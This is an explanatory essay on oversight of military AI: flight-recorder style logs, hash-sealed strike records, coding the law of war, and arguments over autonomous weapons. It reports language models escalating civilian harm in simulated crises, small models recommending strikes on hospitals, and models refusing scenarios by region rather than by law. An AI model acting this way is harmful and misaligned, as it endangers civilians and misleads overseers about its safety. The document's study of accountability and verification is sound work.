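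Language models that search databases and use other software need a longer record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log the inputs, the tools the agent calls, the outputs, the plans it rejected and the influence of any information it retrieved. Retrieved information would matter most in a case like Minab, where the mistake was already in the database, and the log would have to include the old entry and the date of the image behind it. The model's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence than the log because it doesn't always match what produced the answer.

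An army also needs records of the attacks that went well and of the proposals its officers refused. Without them, nobody can tell whether 14 seconds was unusually short or normal for that headquarters. If independent reviewers had access to a log of when officers opened and approved each file, they could settle the argument over how long Israeli officers spent on each name from Lavender.

### The ethical black box

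Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, the "ethical black box". *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. The box stores the robot's sensor data, the commands it sent to its motors, what the motors did and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Each record carries the date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot interfere with the robot. In a weapon, this would mean that commanders need not fear the recorder will block a shot at an incoming missile.

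Winfield's team built and tested ethical black boxes for two research robots, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft standard is for robots that work among people, such as care robots, and an army would have to change it in several ways.

When the memory is full, the box overwrites the oldest records. This is fine if someone notices an accident the same day, but the US Air Force's letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family came almost a year after his death. The draft also makes recording camera images and decisions optional, so a box could meet the standard while storing little more than the time.

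The box also has no protection against forgery. It adds a checksum to each record, a short number calculated from the contents, to reveal accidental damage. If the checksum were just the sum of all the digits, someone could change a confidence of 62 to 92 and keep the sum the same by taking 3 off another digit that nobody will look at. The draft's checksum is better than that, but it is not designed to resist deliberate forgery.

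A black box would work well alongside a blocking observer. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends that the black box also record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor. If a governor like Arkin's let through an attack on a hospital, investigators could use the recording to see whether the governor had received a false label or applied a bad rule.

Aviation offers a way of running inquiries as well as a recording device. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, explain that accident investigators ask what happened, why, and what to change. Investigators keep this work separate from assigning blame so that pilots and engineers will speak openly. An army can copy this only in part, because a wrongful strike may be a crime and prosecutors will want the same recording. Operators may resent this use of the recording, but Skitka's experiments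 on accountability suggest that it could also make them more careful.

### Sealed records

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) addresses forgery. It looks for a way to verify a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. A software change can make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous, so inspecting a drone before a war is almost no proof of compliance. The paper proposes checking after an attack whether a person ordered it.

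Their method relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code. Changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody can in practice work back from the code to the file or forge a second file to match it. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes the procedure in more detail. Here it is with invented times and shortened codes:

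1. At 14:02:05 an operator selects a lorry, and at 14:02:31 orders a drone to fire. The console saves the video on the screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this file.
2. A device at the console computes the file's hash, 7c1e, and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software are public.
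3. The console sends the code and the time to a second glass box on the drone, which also records that the drone fired at 14:02:33.
4. At the next inspection, an international body copies the codes and times from both boxes. It does not see the video.
5. Eight months later the body asks for the file and computes the hash again. If the result is 7c1e, the file is unaltered. If someone has changed 14:02:05 to 14:01:05 to make the decision look slower, the result is something quite different, such as b940.

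The times show that the order came before the shot, and the code on the drone shows that it was in contact with that console. A shot with no earlier order would suggest that the drone had fired by itself. An army cannot hide the attack by deleting the file, because the inspectors have the file's code.

An army could stage a video of an operator at a console and seal it, so a seal doesn't prove that a record is true. Altmann accepts that researchers still have to study cheating systematically, and that the scheme needs development and testing. Even without cheating, an attack would pass if an officer approved a machine's suggestion after five seconds, because the officer would still have given an order. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to judge each target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a film of someone's hands can't show whether a commander did so. Sealing the items in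 the table above would help more.

Gubrud and Altmann also say that a state could reveal only selected details to an inquiry. One hash for the whole file does not allow this, because inspectors need the complete file to recompute it. The army would have to add a long random number to each item and hash each one separately. Without the random number, anyone could uncover a short entry such as "AI used: yes" by hashing both possible answers and comparing the codes. With separate hashes, the army could have answered the question about al-Rawi's death by disclosing one entry, without revealing anything else about the strike.

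### Secrecy, capture and custody

Armies will worry that the records could reveal secrets. Altmann replies that the codes reveal nothing and that each country can keep its own files until they no longer matter to the fighting, probably for months and not much longer than a year. This is mostly convincing, but the inspectors' list includes the time of each attack, so an enemy who stole it could learn how many attacks took place and when. A video can also show how good a sensor is, which an army may want to keep secret for far longer than a year.

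An enemy may also capture the recorder. The army can encrypt its contents and keep the key at home, and the glass box holds only codes and times. But encryption also keeps out honest investigators. Outsiders learned most of what they know about the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia from a computer whose data were unencrypted.

Custody is the hardest problem, because the army under suspicion keeps the file. A hash can reveal tampering, but it cannot force the army to release the file. The Pentagon has yet to publish its findings on Minab. Courts do not always order disclosure either. Airwars went to a British tribunal to obtain the defence ministry's assessment of the only civilian death the ministry had accepted in ten years of bombing Islamic State. The tribunal let the ministry withhold the documents, although it criticised the lack of any published procedure, according to Airwars' *Secrecy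 around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*. Sealed records would at least let everyone know that a particular file existed, so a refusal to release it would be obvious.

Somebody outside the army has to hold the codes. The treaty body that Gubrud and Altmann have in mind does not exist, and it would be unwise to count on one. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, studied 128 arms control agreements and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes until there is a treaty. A national court or a parliament's auditor could do the same for its own country's armed forces.

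Many drones explode on their targets and destroy any recorder on board. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack, but this works only if they have a link. Otherwise, investigators have to rely on the wreckage, which has the advantage that the suspected army doesn't control it. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones and lose so many that there is plenty to examine. Recovered drones may contain flight logs and images, unless a self-destruct charge has destroyed them or encryption has made them unreadable.

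Cost is a weak argument against recording. An hour of screen recording takes up about 1 gigabyte, so 20 minutes for each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first month in Iran would take up about 4.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Raw sensor data would need far more space, but armies already store much of it.

### What armed forces require

No military is publicly known to require a record like the one in the table for every AI-assisted attack. Altmann says that armed forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, so video of many strikes probably exists. Records are more likely to lack the model version, the recommendation and what the operator did with it.

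The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires staff to clearly label any document or image that AI helped to produce. They must also track every version of the data that influence a system's output, and monitor the system's performance in use. But the published directive does not require a log of each attack, and its cover note describes many of the rules as an "aiming point" because the supporting tools are still in development.

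Airwars reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Project Maven's image recognition, has a standard label for intelligence products made by AI. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to software that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The extended directive would be a natural place for a logging rule, though the article does not mention one.

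Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to require traceability in all military AI systems, partly because errors the user could not see can remain invisible in later reports. Negotiators in Geneva, however, have removed traceability from their text on autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk civilian systems to keep automatic logs but exempts military ones. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) stresses that a log does not by itself satisfy the Act's separate duty of human oversight, because someone with the authority to change things has to read it.

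## Whether the law of war can be written into software

An observer can catch only the breaches that someone has described in terms a program can test. It is easier to describe "do not fire outside this boundary" in such terms than "do not cause excessive civilian harm". Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, believes that engineers can eventually describe enough of the law for armed robots to obey it better than soldiers do. Many critics doubt this, and some would object to such robots even if he were right.

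### The case for a more lawful machine

Arkin argues that soldiers break the law of war partly because they are afraid, angry or exhausted, which machines are not. He also argues that engineers can turn at least some legal rules into instructions, so a machine that follows them could kill fewer people unlawfully than soldiers do. He does not claim that the machine would be perfect.

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* relies on a 2006 survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army surgeon general's office for its evidence of soldiers' failings. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. About 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Of the soldiers, 45% did not agree that they would report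 a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, as did 60% of the marines.

The survey links anger to misconduct, but the 10% figure covers kicks and broken property, so it can't show how many unlawful killings a calmer force would avoid. Calm people also commit many of the worst crimes. Arkin's list of reasons for killing civilians in war includes ethnic cleansing, looting and military usefulness. A robot would have no such motives, but its commander might, and a commander who wants to bomb a village can leave the rule against it out of the robot's software.

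The idea that machines lack soldiers' weaknesses is older than Arkin's work. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson, a Pentagon official, speaking of robots in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." The biggest advantage is probably that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether a speeding car holds a bomber or a frightened family. A robot can let the car come closer, and if it does hold a bomber, the army loses a robot. This works only if the army is willing to lose the robot, which is easier with a cheap drone than with an armoured vehicle.

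A machine without fear or anger also has no pity. Arkin cites a study of American infantry in the Second World War which found that only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions. Historians have since disputed the figure, but if it is even roughly right, reluctance to kill has saved many lives, some of them civilian. Heller (2023) disputes that lawful fighting requires human compassion. He has a point, since an army can't rely on compassion from a man who has just lost a friend. Still, a comparison that counts soldiers' anger but not their mercy will be biased in the machine's favor.

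Language models can also choose more harmful strikes as a crisis continues. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three language models play nations in 90 simulated crises. He assigned each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, an expected number of civilian deaths. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have copied a pattern from human writing about war, or responded to the worsening crisis as human players might have done. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use.

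Even if a machine breaks the law less often than soldiers, it may not reduce the number of unlawful deaths. Suppose a unit carries out 100 attacks, of which 5% are unlawful. If a machine lowers the rate to 2% but makes 400 attacks possible, the number of unlawful attacks rises from five to eight. Shoker and Dorsey say in *Testing the Limits* that there is poor public evidence that AI systematically reduces civilian casualties. They point to the nearly 1,700 civilian deaths that Airwars documented in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. That total does not show how many people would have died without AI, and no published study makes this comparison.

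Arkin's proposal is narrower than his argument. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards, and he expects them to work only under "bounded morality", meaning narrow missions whose rules engineers can work out beforehand. His *Counterpoint* gives three examples: clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. The perimeter is the most convincing example because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to be there, though a defector might walk across it with his hands up. Clearing rooms is less convincing because a room in an ordinary house may have a family in it.

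### Distinction

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports that critics' core objection to autonomous weapons is that computers cannot exercise the human-level judgement needed to tell lawful from unlawful targets. This objection has little force against a missile that homes on enemy radars, because the missile only has to recognise a signal that few civilian objects emit. It is much stronger against a weapon that targets people.

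A soldier becomes an unlawful target once he is out of the fight. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, lists those whom attackers must spare: anyone in enemy hands, anyone defenceless through wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. An image model could learn to recognise raised hands and white flags. It would have more trouble with a man lying still in a trench, whom the law allows soldiers to attack if he is asleep but not if he is unconscious. A wounded man who crawls towards a medic keeps his protection, but he loses it if he crawls to a rifle and picks it up. Arkin lists the recognition of such people among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve.

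Surrender also requires action from both sides. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* distinguishes the attempt to surrender from its processing and completion. A drone with no link to an operator can hold its fire, but it cannot take a prisoner, and the person who surrendered may pick up their weapon again when it leaves. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, accepts weapons that, like artillery shells, cannot recognise surrender, if their targets have only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. He objects to weapons that search for a long time, because the longer the search lasts, the more likely it is that someone will surrender during it.

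If a man walks along a road at dusk with something long over his shoulder, a better camera can show whether it is a hoe or a rifle, but not whether he is a fighter. Farmers carry rifles against thieves, and a man with a shovel may be burying a bomb. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so the attacker has to work out what the man is doing and why. When in doubt, the attacker must treat him as a civilian, but programming that rule requires deciding how much doubt is enough. If software attacks men who are 95% likely to be fighters, and that percentage is accurate, one in 20 of those it attacks will be a civilian. The law doesn't set a percentage, so an engineer would have to pick one or a general would have to approve it.

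A bus that carried troops an hour ago was a lawful target then because of its use. If it is now driving back to fetch more soldiers, it probably still is, because the law also considers an object's intended purpose. If it has returned to its school route, it is a civilian object again. The bus looks the same from the air in either case. A camera that followed it for the whole hour would help, but the bus's history matters only as evidence of what the driver will do next. A program could apply a cautious rule, such as attacking a bus only while soldiers are visibly getting on or off, but an army using it would have to accept missing some lawful targets.

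### Proportionality

The hardest rule to program is the one against excessive civilian harm, though some cases are clear. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign gave two examples. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing a field nearby.

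The committee wrote that cases between these extremes often require comparing unlike quantities. It listed questions that the law leaves open: what value to give the military advantage and the civilian harm, what to include in each total, over what time and area to measure them, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians. It suggested using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the test, and expected reasonable commanders to disagree in close cases.

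Two such commanders might consider striking the same rocket launcher beside a block of flats. Both expect the strike to kill six civilians, and both score its military advantage as 4 on the same scale. Each follows the rule that expected civilian deaths must not exceed *k* times the advantage, where *k* is the number of deaths the commander will accept per point. The first commander sets *k* at 1, so the limit is four deaths and the strike is unlawful. The second sets *k* at 2, so the limit is eight and the strike may go ahead. Both have the facts right, but they weigh the civilian lives against the military advantage differently.

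Researchers have looked for an accepted value of this coefficient and not found one. Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 234 American and Israeli officers, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. Neither the experts nor the officers agreed among themselves, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," Sulitzeanu-Kenan said of the coefficient. Experts and officers did, however, do well at taking the relevant facts into account, unlike laypeople, according to the abstract of the study, *Unreliable Protection* (2020).

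Israeli officers in the study tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. This is hard to reconcile with the thresholds for civilian deaths that Israeli intelligence staff later described for the war in Gaza, which the army denies. An officer's answers to a questionnaire may not reliably predict what the same officer will approve in a war.

Armies do use fixed numbers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces classed a strike as high-collateral if they expected 30 or more civilian deaths, and the defense secretary or the president then had to approve it, according to a study of leaked documents that Drinkall cites. A strike below that threshold did not need their approval but could still be unlawful.

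The same number would determine much more if software used it as the final test. The software would allow a strike that kills 29 people to destroy a fuel truck, but block one that kills 31 to stop an attack on a city. Whoever entered the number would have settled the disagreement between the two commanders months earlier, without knowing whether the launcher had any rockets left. A program that compares only averages would also treat the certain deaths of six people the same as a one-in-ten chance of killing 60 in a shelter. Arkin's table of limits for different grades of target is better than a single number, but someone still has to choose those limits.

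Setting a limit on expected deaths in advance has some advantages. A lawyer with a month to think may choose a lower limit than a brigade commander who lost 12 soldiers that morning, and everyone can later see what the limit was. The danger is that staff come to treat the limit as an allowance. A limit of 15 expected deaths rules out the worst strikes without replacing judgement only if a commander still has to decide on each strike below it.

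### Precautions

The duty to take precautions is more promising for software because much of it consists of searching and comparing. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) divides the duty into seven parts. The table separates what a program could do from what it would leave to a person.

| Duty | What software could do | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Watch for civilians throughout an operation | What care requires in a situation nobody foresaw |
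| Verify the target | Compare sources and flag an old picture | When the checking is enough |
| Choose means and methods that limit harm | Calculate the blast of each weapon from each direction | How much extra cost or danger to accept |
| Choose the least harmful of similar targets | Rank targets by expected civilian deaths | Whether their military value really is similar |
| Refrain from disproportionate attacks | Estimate the harm | Whether it is excessive |
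| Abort if the attack proves unlawful | Detect a train, a crowd or a red cross | What to do when the signs are unclear |
| Warn civilians if circumstances permit | Send the warning | Whether surprise matters more |

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) thinks that a machine may eventually do the tasks in the right-hand column too. He argues that the rules prescribe an analysis but do not require a human to carry it out, and that states have never agreed otherwise. The ICRC reads the same rules as requiring judgements from the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Jensen may be right that the treaty doesn't explicitly exclude machines. Engineers can test whether a program finds the least harmful angle for a bomb, because there is a right answer. Jensen's claim that machines could do the legal analysis "just as effectively" is harder to test,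 because the experts in Statman's study could not supply a right answer for close cases of proportionality.

Software can also raise what the law demands. An attacker must take all feasible precautions, so an army with a program that can fetch yesterday's satellite picture in five seconds will find it hard to justify using a picture from seven years ago. Shoker and Dorsey make this point about civilian-protection tools in general. Human Rights Watch adds that an army that chooses to attack faster than it can check its targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse.

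### What language models get right

Arkin's governor required programmers to write out every rule. A language model has been trained on the treaties and commentaries, and may identify a legal problem that no programmer listed. This weakens the old objection that computers cannot handle context.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. It measured how often a model's recommendation respected a legal constraint that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92%, and the worst of the small models scored 31%. Compressing that model to save memory reduced its score to 7.5%. The small models are the ones that could run on a drone without a communications link, and they often recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

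Most violations happened because a model missed the constraint; it seldom named a rule and then broke it. An observer that reminds a planner of the rules could therefore be useful. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations, the largest share. Military lawyers had turned proportionality into a checklist to score it, so a high score means that a model's output matched their checklist, which other lawyers might dispute.

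The study did not give human officers the same scenarios, so nobody knows whether they would score above or below 92%. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, and Arkin's argument depends on that comparison. Three of the nine models tested also marked the answers. An 8% failure rate across 1,000 legal constraints would mean 80 failures, though newer models would probably score higher.

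### Killing by machine

Some critics would reject even an autonomous weapon that never made a legal mistake. Robert Sparrow's essay *Robots and Respect* argues that even in war people owe their enemies recognition as human beings, and that a machine cannot give it. On this view, being killed by an autonomous weapon wrongs a soldier in a way that being shot by another soldier does not.

The usual reply to the dignity objection is that killing in war has rarely been so personal. A gunner who shells a map square gives no thought to anyone in it, and most people don't consider artillery an affront to dignity. Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing, and that if it is merely a tool people kill with, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Also, if such weapons really did spare civilians whom soldiers would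 have killed, refusing to use them would mean those civilians die. The objection is still a serious one against weapons that pick out individual people, but it barely applies to a system that shoots down missiles and doesn't apply at all to an observer that only stops attacks.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a commander releases a drone over a valley, and it attacks an ambulance. The commander did not intend or expect this, and the programmer did not know the drone would be used there. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which the drone does not have. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

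*Warfare* gives the standard reply that the person who decided to switch the weapon on is a better candidate for blame than the weapon. Arkin agrees that a human must always bear responsibility. Blaming the commander works well if they knew that the drone confused ambulances with lorries, but if nobody could have predicted the error, the law must either punish someone for bad luck or punish no one.

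Safety constraints can make it easier or harder to hold someone responsible for a machine's errors. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of a "moral buffer" between people and what their machines do. A safety component may add to this buffer, since a commander can say that the software approved the strike, and the software's developer can say that the commander made the final decision. An army could reduce the problem by making one named officer sign for each threshold and rule before use. That officer could then be held responsible for a reckless setting, even if nobody was at fault for the individual error.

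### The comfort of a safety label

Constraints may also make people accept weapons they would otherwise have refused. Shoker and Dorsey make this criticism of the AI companies' red lines, which in their view set "a remarkably low bar" and distract from targeting software. Official approval can also mislead. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed a formal weapons review, because the main problem was how the army used them.

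A high refusal rate can mislead a buyer about a model's safety. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, but GPT-5.4 Pro complied with the law less often. The refusals had little to do with law. All three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as bad.

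Similarly, the Pentagon has reported that its civilian-protection centre built an AI assistant and a layer for Maven that shows the civilian surroundings of a target. Together they reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about those surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate.

A working safeguard is worth including even if its manufacturer exaggerates what it does. A detector for red crosses, for example, will save some ambulances. To avoid overstating its value, the manufacturer can report how many times out of 100 the weapon recognised a red cross in daylight tests, and state that the detector gives no added protection to a school.

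### Refusing without authorising

One position between Arkin and his critics is that software may block an attack but never authorise one. A person decides to attack and can state why. The software may block the attack if it finds a red cross, a crowd or an outdated picture. If it finds none of these, the attack still rests on the person's decision alone. Galliott and Scholz's "minimally-just" weapon comes close to this.

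The law has a similar imbalance. An attacker needs positive grounds to strike, but the ICRC's *Precautions in attack* says the duty to stop applies as soon as it is apparent that the attack is unlawful. Software that recognises only clear cases can help with stopping, even though it could not have made the original judgement. For example, it can block an attack on a refugee camp without being able to assess whether an attack on a rocket launcher beside a block of flats would be lawful.

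Automation bias also does less harm when the software can only advise against attacks. In Holbrook's experiment, people usually changed their decision when a robot's advice contradicted it, even though the advice was random. Under this restriction, the same bias makes people call off attacks, including some on lawful targets, but does not lead them to launch attacks they had decided against.

Calling off an attack can also kill people. If a ship's gun does not fire at an incoming missile, the crew may die, and a launcher that survives may hit a town. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) accepts automatic fire where people cannot react in time, but never against human targets. Where there is time, it wants the system to wait for a human decision. The exception for automatic fire seems sensible because it covers targets such as missiles, which cannot surrender.

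A harder problem is that people treat the lack of an objection as approval. An officer with 200 targets to review will soon assume that any target the software doesn't flag is cleared, and the software will in effect be authorising attacks. Armies could counter this by having officers record their reasons before the check runs, and by never displaying an approval signal. They would also have to measure whether officers reject fewer bad targets once the software is in use.

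The rule would also exclude some weapons, such as a drone that searches for people with no communications link to an operator. No one can make the individual decision to attack, so the drone's recognition software makes it. Defenders of such a drone would say that the commander authorised every attack in the area by launching it. That may be good enough for tanks in an empty desert, but over a road with farmers and buses, the commander has approved attacks on people whom nobody has yet seen.

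## Whether constraints weaken the side that adopts them

Many officials accept that a weapon that picks its own targets may kill the wrong people. Some still argue that their country needs such weapons because its enemies will have them. This argument deserves a serious answer, because people also die when a constraint makes their side lose battles.

### The competitive argument

If six missiles appear 20 kilometres from a warship, each flying at 300 metres a second, they will hit in 67 seconds. An officer who takes 20 seconds to check each one will have checked three by then. Navies solved this problem decades ago by letting weapons fire automatically. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, tells Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the 1980s. One example is the Phalanx,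 a ship's gun that an operator can switch to automatic fire when too many missiles are coming in.

The competitive argument extends this reasoning to the rest of the battlefield. *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (Harper, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wants American troops to assume that they will be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time". If jamming cuts seven radio links in ten, an army whose drones wait for a person's approval can use only three drones in ten, while an enemy without that rule can use all of its drones. The army that waits loses soldiers and perhaps the war, and civilians may then have to live under the side with fewer scruples.

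Hegseth wrote in the January memo from the Department of War that "speed wins", and that officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war". In May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries can now do. He cited a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The Pentagon wants to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. By November Michael was emphasizing restraint more. "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael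 Says*. The two statements are compatible because the directive has never defined "appropriate".

The examples in which seconds matter mostly involve shooting at missiles, which have no civilians inside. They justify an exception for missile defence, which even the campaigners at ICRAC accept, but not for a drone that hunts people along a road. Jamming is a better argument against constraints, though terminal guidance already lets a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen. NATO officials planning a drone network for the alliance's eastern flank want AI to help fly the drones while people decide what to hit, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian version of a Politico story. Major Ben Schiff, a US officer working on the network, said that armies don't have a million pilots but that people can still decide what each drone does. His plan needs a working link at the moment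 of decision, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of jamming.

The argument also applies much more to some safeguards than to others. Human approval takes time and requires a communications link, while timers, recorders and simple rule-checking software add almost no delay. An army could drop human approval for some weapons and keep every other constraint.

### The British debate

At the end of May 2026, Charles Clover reported in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that British ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose targets. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told him that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". Carns said Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

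Existing British policy does not clearly require a person to pick each target. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and Carns could insist that his views were consistent with this wording. He pointed out that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. International lawyers told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. Making human involvement optional, as some officials want, would still be a change, because Britain told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop weapons that operate without such involvement, and that no state should.

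Ministers have not publicly dropped the requirement. In April Luke Pollard, another defence minister, wrote that the department "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement (Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces* (2026)). Carns had left his post by 6 July, when Louise Sandher-Jones answered questions as armed forces minister (Hansard's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026)). Pollard repeated the commitment around the start of December, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. He also said that autonomous weapons can reduce risks to personnel and operate in areas an enemy has closed off (UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*).

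In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for safeguards such as mandatory testing and warn that without them, Britain's investment in autonomous systems may undermine the security it is supposed to deliver. They put the planned investment at more than $6.6 billion by 2030 and describe an August agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data.

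The British government has made a similar argument. In 2024 it told a House of Lords committee that Britain's adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible" with AI. In the same reply, it said that only a safe and responsible approach would "allow us to develop the AI-enabled capability we require", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*. If that is true, at least some constraints make an army stronger.

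### Friendly fire

The best evidence comes from the Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and the missiles killed nobody in the coalition.

The Patriots also shot down the British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US batteries. Two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

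This rate was high partly because enemy missiles were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile. The two friendly-fire shootdowns amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up almost a fifth of the engagements.

The panel identified several causes, including weak data links between units and an identification system that performed very poorly. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a month with only nine missiles, and recommended giving operators more control. The Army could have prevented some of the trouble long before the war, without slowing crews in combat. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the fault nor taught crews about it.

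FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery in the Tornado case was in "autonomous mode" and connects this with the battery's communications equipment. The term probably meant that the crew was working without data from other units, not that the system fired by itself, because people made the decision to fire. However, they had little independent information to check the machine against.

People also shoot down their own side's aircraft, so a fair assessment of an autonomous weapon would compare its record with theirs. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely.

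### Trust, allies and escalation

Commanders may refuse to use a weapon they don't trust. After the 2003 shootdowns, US commanders barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Army then had to fight without the faster mode it had paid for. This is one case, and there is no public count of how often commanders have restricted AI weapons for the same reason.

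An unreliable weapon can also hit an ally. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of jamming, which their autonomy was supposed to overcome.

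Allies who fight together may also have different rules. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines a shared network in which one country requires a person to authorise every attack and another allows autonomous attacks inside an agreed area. The cautious country could learn afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbid. Oktenli proposes that each country declare its threshold in machine-readable form, and that the network apply the strictest one and log it. A country that wants to move fast would then have to accept its most cautious partner's rule or fight outside the network.

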